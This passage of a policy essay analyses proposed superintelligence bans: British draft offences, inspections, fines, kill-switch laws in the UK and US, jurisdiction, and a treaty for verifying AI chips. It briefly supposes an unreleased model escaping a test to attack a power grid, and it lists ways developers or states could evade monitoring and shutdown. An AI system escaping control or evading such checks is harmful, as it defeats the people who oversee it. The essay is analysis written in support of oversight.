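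The draft does not let inspectors force entry. Summit's staff could get up to two years in prison for obstructing them, but police would need a search warrant, and Summit could wipe its servers while they obtained one. The Home Secretary could reduce this risk by serving preservation notices on both Summit and its landlord, which holds the disks. The notices should arrive when the inspectors do, because an earlier notice would warn Summit.

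Once inside, inspectors could operate the model, use its tools and require Summit's engineers to help. They could also forbid Summit from watching or recording the tests. This is sensible, because a company that knew the questions could train its next model to pass. But the secrecy would cause trouble at trial, because the House of Lords held in *R v H* (2004) that the prosecution must disclose material or drop the case if withholding it would make the trial unfair. To avoid this, inspectors could run two sets of tests, keeping one secret and using the other in court.

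Section 9 of the draft also makes it an offence to intentionally operate a superintelligent system, with no exception for officials. Read literally, this means an inspector who tested Summit's model and proved that it was superintelligent would have broken the law. A judge would surely find that section 25 authorised the test, but the drafters should still add an exception, if only to specify the containment that inspectors must use.

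### Orders to stop

A suspension notice can require Summit to stop an activity or stop using its chips. An emergency direction can do the same when nobody has broken the law, for example if a lawful model suddenly becomes very good at hacking. An emergency direction lasts at most six months, and the Home Secretary must consider proportionality and less restrictive measures, and explain any renewal to Parliament. A suspension notice requires a belief that someone has broken or will break the law, but it has none of these safeguards and no maximum length, so a mistaken suspension could last for years.

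Neither order comes with its own right of appeal. Summit could ask for judicial review, but judges usually defer to ministers on national security. A specialist tribunal that could hear the company within a week would protect innocent developers without leaving a dangerous system running, provided the order stayed in force until the hearing.

If Summit ignored the order, the government might be unable to make the landlord cut the power. An emergency direction can go only to someone who develops or operates the AI system, and a landlord arguably does neither. The Home Secretary could send the landlord a suspension notice only if the landlord had broken the law or seemed likely to. The maximum penalty for defying an emergency direction is also surprisingly light. It is two years in prison, a fine or both, the same as for refusing to give an inspector a document. Prosecutors could also charge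 Summit with reckless development, but that would take much longer to prove.

A trial might begin a year or more after the inspection. The preservation notice would require Summit to keep the weights in the meantime, so a suspected superintelligence would stay with the company accused of building it. Officials should instead take one sealed copy as evidence and supervise the deletion of all other copies.

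### Can a fine deter a large company?

A company convicted of developing superintelligence could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. The court could add up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each further day of the offence. For a company with an annual turnover of £20 billion, the maximum fines are

- 10% × £20 billion = £2 billion, and
- 5% × (£20 billion ÷ 365) ≈ £2.7 million for each further day.

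A whole year of defiance would add only about £1 billion.

Suppose this company thinks it has a 1% chance of building a system worth £1 trillion, an expected gain of £10 billion. It also thinks it has a 50% chance of being convicted, in which case it would lose the system and pay a £2 billion fine. On average, it gains £5 billion by going ahead (50% × £10 billion) and pays £1 billion in fines (50% × £2 billion), so the fine alone does not deter it. For the company to break even, a conviction would have to cost it £10 billion on top of the loss of the system.

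Forfeiture might make up the difference. Section 17 covers training data, research records, chips and computing infrastructure as well as weights. A company that stood to lose an £8 billion data centre as well as £2 billion in fines would have no financial reason to go ahead. But a company that rents its chips has much less to lose. The section has no exception for innocent owners, so on its face a court would have to confiscate, and normally destroy, chips that Summit had rented. Judges might refuse, since the European Convention on Human Rights protects property. Fining Summit for the value of the chips it used would be fairer.

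Turnover is also a poor measure of what a start-up can afford. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in 2025, before it had a product. A company with no sales would face a maximum fine of £18 million, a little less than the price of 800 H100s in 2025. Larger companies might try to get the same maximum by running the project through a new subsidiary, because the draft counts the turnover of the "person" convicted rather than the whole group. The maximum should also take account of the group's turnover and the money spent on the project.

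Even a well-designed fine would not deter directors who expected their system to make them more powerful than the government that collected it.

### What prison adds

Prison would punish directors personally, whereas shareholders can pay their fines. The court would consider each offender's role and seniority, so a chief executive could expect a much longer sentence than an engineer. The threat of prison would probably have its greatest effect on recruitment. Scher and colleagues quote David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant amount of compute to develop a leading model. Most people with those skills can earn a great deal in lawful jobs.

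Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence does. A director who expects to escape detection will not care much whether the maximum sentence is 20 years or life. Harsh sentences also give anyone who has already taken part a strong reason to stay silent, so a draft law that threatens engineers with life imprisonment needs generous immunity for those who come forward.

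### The American agency and the "corporate death penalty"

Sanders and Casar would give enforcement to a new cabinet-level agency, advised by a board of AI experts. The British draft gives it to the Home Secretary, who could delegate inspections to a public authority but would remain responsible for them. A dedicated agency would not have to compete with policing and immigration for its minister's attention and could build up its own technical staff, but it would probably take longer to start work. The US Department of Homeland Security opened two months after Congress created it in November 2002, but it mostly took over existing agencies.

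Under both arrangements, a politician decides whether to investigate a company that the government may regard as a national champion. An expert board could make warnings harder to suppress, but only if it could publish its advice without permission. The sponsors' summary does not mention publication.

The summary does not define the "corporate death penalty" either. The phrase usually means dissolving a company or revoking its right to do business. Both penalties would deter a large company much more than the British fine. If the company in the example were worth £200 billion, a 50% chance of dissolution would cost its shareholders £100 billion on average, 20 times what they could expect to gain. But a company that had already broken the law would have no further penalty to fear and might as well finish the prohibited work. A liquidator might also sell the model's weights to another developer,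 so officials would need to secure them before dissolving the company.

Dissolution is hard to reverse. A jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, and the firm gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then most of the firm's 85,000 staff had left. Instead of dissolving a company, a court could transfer its lawful business to new owners, which would punish the shareholders and spare most of the employees.

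The sponsors compare their maximum sentence of 20 years for individuals to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Helping certain foreign nuclear weapons programmes also carries a maximum of 20 years, but making an atomic weapon in the United States without authority carries at least 25 years.

### Kill switches

A kill switch is a legal power to have an AI system shut down, together with the equipment that makes this possible. Sobel's amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would fill the gap over landlords, because regulations under it could let a minister send the shutdown order directly to the data centre. Operators would have to install the shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on what went wrong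 and fix it before restarting.

To use the shutdown power, a minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important network and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services. ControlAI promotes the amendment as a legal definition of superintelligence, but the shutdown power does not depend on that definition, which appears only in a list of dangers that a minister must report on every six months.

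The bigger weakness is that the minister could shut down an AI system only if it was available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. If a laboratory's unreleased model escaped from a test and attacked the electricity grid, the minister might have no power to shut it down. The minister would have to report each shutdown to Parliament within seven days. Operators could ask the High Court for relief, including compensation, when officials closed premises or switched off systems because an operator had broken the rules. However, the amendment does not expressly extend this right to the minister's shutdown orders.

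The Commons considered the amendment on 16 June 2026, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones later proposed similar powers in the Lords. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reported his proposal alongside a call for British firms to rely less on foreign technology. A British minister could not switch off a data centre in Virginia, even if British hospitals depended on it.

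The American AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would apply in the country where most of the leading developers are based. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order that a model be slowed down, restricted or shut down completely, in proportion to the threat. Developers would also have to report certain incidents and preserve the model's weights and records for investigators. The maximum penalties would be $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

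A penalty of $20 million a day adds up to $7.3 billion a year, which would be significant even for a large company. But the act would generally cover only systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and that earn their developer at least $500 million a year, so a well-funded start-up with no customers could escape it entirely. The threshold should depend on how much a developer has spent, regardless of what it earns.

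Neither kill switch would stop all copies of a model. If someone had stolen the weights or put them online, shutting down the original would achieve little. A kill switch works best when the developer notices the problem early and still controls every copy.

### Work done abroad

Section 38 of ControlAI's draft limits its offences to activities in the United Kingdom, so work done wholly abroad is not an offence. An activity counts if a "substantial part" of its technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in the UK. Anyone who directs, controls or materially influences work in the UK also counts as doing it there, so a chief executive in California could commit an offence by running a laboratory in London.

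| Situation | Offence under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Executives in California direct a laboratory in London | Yes |
| Executives in London direct engineers and chips in Norway | Unclear |
| Summit moves all its staff and chips to Norway | No, for work after the move |
| A foreign laboratory publishes the weights of a superintelligence | No |
| Someone in Britain knowingly downloads and runs those weights | Yes |

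The second case depends on the meaning of "substantial part". Prosecutors would argue that most of the organisational steps happen in London. The defence would answer that those steps are only a small part of the project, and courts should prefer the narrower of two reasonable readings. The draft is therefore clearer about foreigners who direct work in Britain than about Britons who direct it abroad.

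Summit could avoid the problem by leaving Britain entirely. Engineers can move abroad, and a developer can rent chips in another country within days. Britain would lose the jobs and tax revenue, and people in Britain would face the same danger as before. Relocation is a smaller threat to an American ban, because so much of the industry's staff, money and computing power is in the United States, but it is still a threat.

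Parliament could go further by applying the ban to British citizens and companies anywhere in the world, as the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 does. This would stop Summit's British directors from escaping the ban by moving to Norway. It would also expose British engineers who already work for American laboratories to life imprisonment for work that is legal where they live. Limiting the rule to directors and companies that left Britain to avoid the ban would be fairer.

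Section 38 would leave Britain unable to prosecute a foreign laboratory that published its weights. British users could commit an offence by running them, but the police could hardly search every computer able to run them. Theft presents the same difficulty, because the draft does not require developers to protect their weights. A foreign group could steal a lawful British model and train it further abroad. It would be useful to add a duty to secure the most capable models.

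Governments might also build superintelligence in secret. The draft says that its prohibitions apply to the Crown, but it doesn't say the same of Part 4, which contains the inspections, notices and penalties. In *R (Black) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2017), the Supreme Court held that the ban on smoking in workplaces did not bind state prisons, because the statute neither said that it bound the Crown nor clearly implied it. The ban on superintelligence would therefore bind a secret military laboratory, but inspectors might have no right to enter it. Part 4 should bind the Crown too, and inspectors of government projects should report to a committee of Parliament rather than to the Home Secretary, who belongs to the government they would be investigating.

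### Checking on other countries

MIRI's draft agreement is meant to solve the problem of foreign laboratories. Each member country would have 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-H100 limit and move it into a declared facility. The country would then register the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and update the register at least every 90 days. No chip could be moved without approval, and a broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction. The register in ControlAI's draft would be of limited help in tracking chips, since it records customers and their share of compute but not where the chips are.

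Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This looks feasible because the supply chain is narrow. Scher (2025) guessed in an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that about three factories made nearly all the main processors for AI chips. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making them.

Even if inspectors knew where the chips were, they would still need to distinguish running an existing model, which the agreement allows, from training a large new one. If they could not, the owner would have to switch the chips off. The table shows which methods are ready.

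| Method | State of development | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and sales records | In use | Smuggled chips may not appear |
| Satellite images and power data | In use | They reveal little about clusters much smaller than 1,000 chips |
| Resident inspectors, cameras and seals | In use at nuclear sites | They cover only declared sites |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Technically possible | Developers may learn to train over slow connections |
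| Repeating a sample of declared work | Early research | The owner may run other work on undeclared chips |
| Chips that report their own use | Two to five years away, on the estimate MIRI uses | A state that owns the chips may tamper with them |

The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals, according to Scher and colleagues. But chips are much easier to hide than reactors. The researchers estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even if the total were only 100,000 and inspectors found 99% of them, the remaining 1,000 chips, once connected, could complete a prohibited training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month.

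Many of the strongest doubts come from the agreement's supporters. Scher calls verifying a research ban "one of our big question marks". He worries that the United States and China might each hide some chips and a few leading scientists before inspections began, because each suspected the other of doing so. He also points out that verification becomes much harder once AI does most of the research. Inspectors can interview a few thousand scientists about their work, but they would then have to check what millions of copies of existing models were doing.

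Challenge inspections are supposed to expose secret sites. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision by the agreement's executive council, and could face up to 20 such inspections a year. But the council would start with two members, the United States and China, and every inspection would need the consent of both, so either could veto an inspection of its own laboratories. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, that an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. Even so, no member of the convention has ever requested a challenge inspection.

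If the council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, demand that the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb facilities, including those of countries that never joined. They would have to explain each attack publicly and stop when the threat ended, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

Scher and colleagues base this partly on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter. The charter refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would deny that training a model is an armed attack. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of countries outside it. The practical objection is stronger, because although the United States might bomb a data centre in a small country, bombing one in China could start a nuclear war. To restrain the United States and China, its two most important members,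 the agreement would have to rely mainly on early detection and each side's fear that the other would resume development.

A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. Few governments would do this voluntarily. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install kill switches in each other's data centres, so that each could disable the other's chips if the other withdrew. This would make cheating less attractive, but each country would have to trust the other not to use the switches during an unrelated dispute over Taiwan.

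### Inspectors and seized models

All these methods depend on inspectors who understand the systems well. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and a regulator would have to recruit from this small group at government salaries. A ban might make recruitment easier by putting some of them out of work. But inspectors hired from these companies could be lenient with former colleagues, so they should not examine companies where they recently worked or still own shares.

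Inspection could start with a small staff. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and a similar arrangement at the ten largest AI laboratories would need only 20. Resident inspectors would already be in the building when something went wrong, and they would know which engineers to ask. They should move to another company every few years so that they don't become too friendly with the people they inspect.

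Seized models would be harder to manage. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and would fit on a portable drive. Inspectors could copy such a model under section 25, and anyone who stole the copy would have the product of perhaps billions of pounds of research. The draft restricts how officials may use confidential information but sets no security standard for storing it.

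A sensible standard would allow one encrypted copy of the weights, on a machine with no network connection, and require two officials from different agencies to unlock it. Weights on a disconnected disk cannot do anything, so the danger begins when somebody runs the model. To run it, the government would need its own isolated data centre. Otherwise it would have to use the suspect's, where the staff who built the system might have left a hidden way in.

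After a conviction, the court could delay the model's destruction only if investigators or prosecutors needed the model. The draft puts no limit on the delay, and a government holding a working superintelligence might prolong the investigation to keep it. A judge should therefore review the exception every few months and hear from someone required to argue for destruction. Even then, officials could prove only that they had destroyed the copies they knew about, so access logs from before the seizure would be among the most important evidence to preserve.
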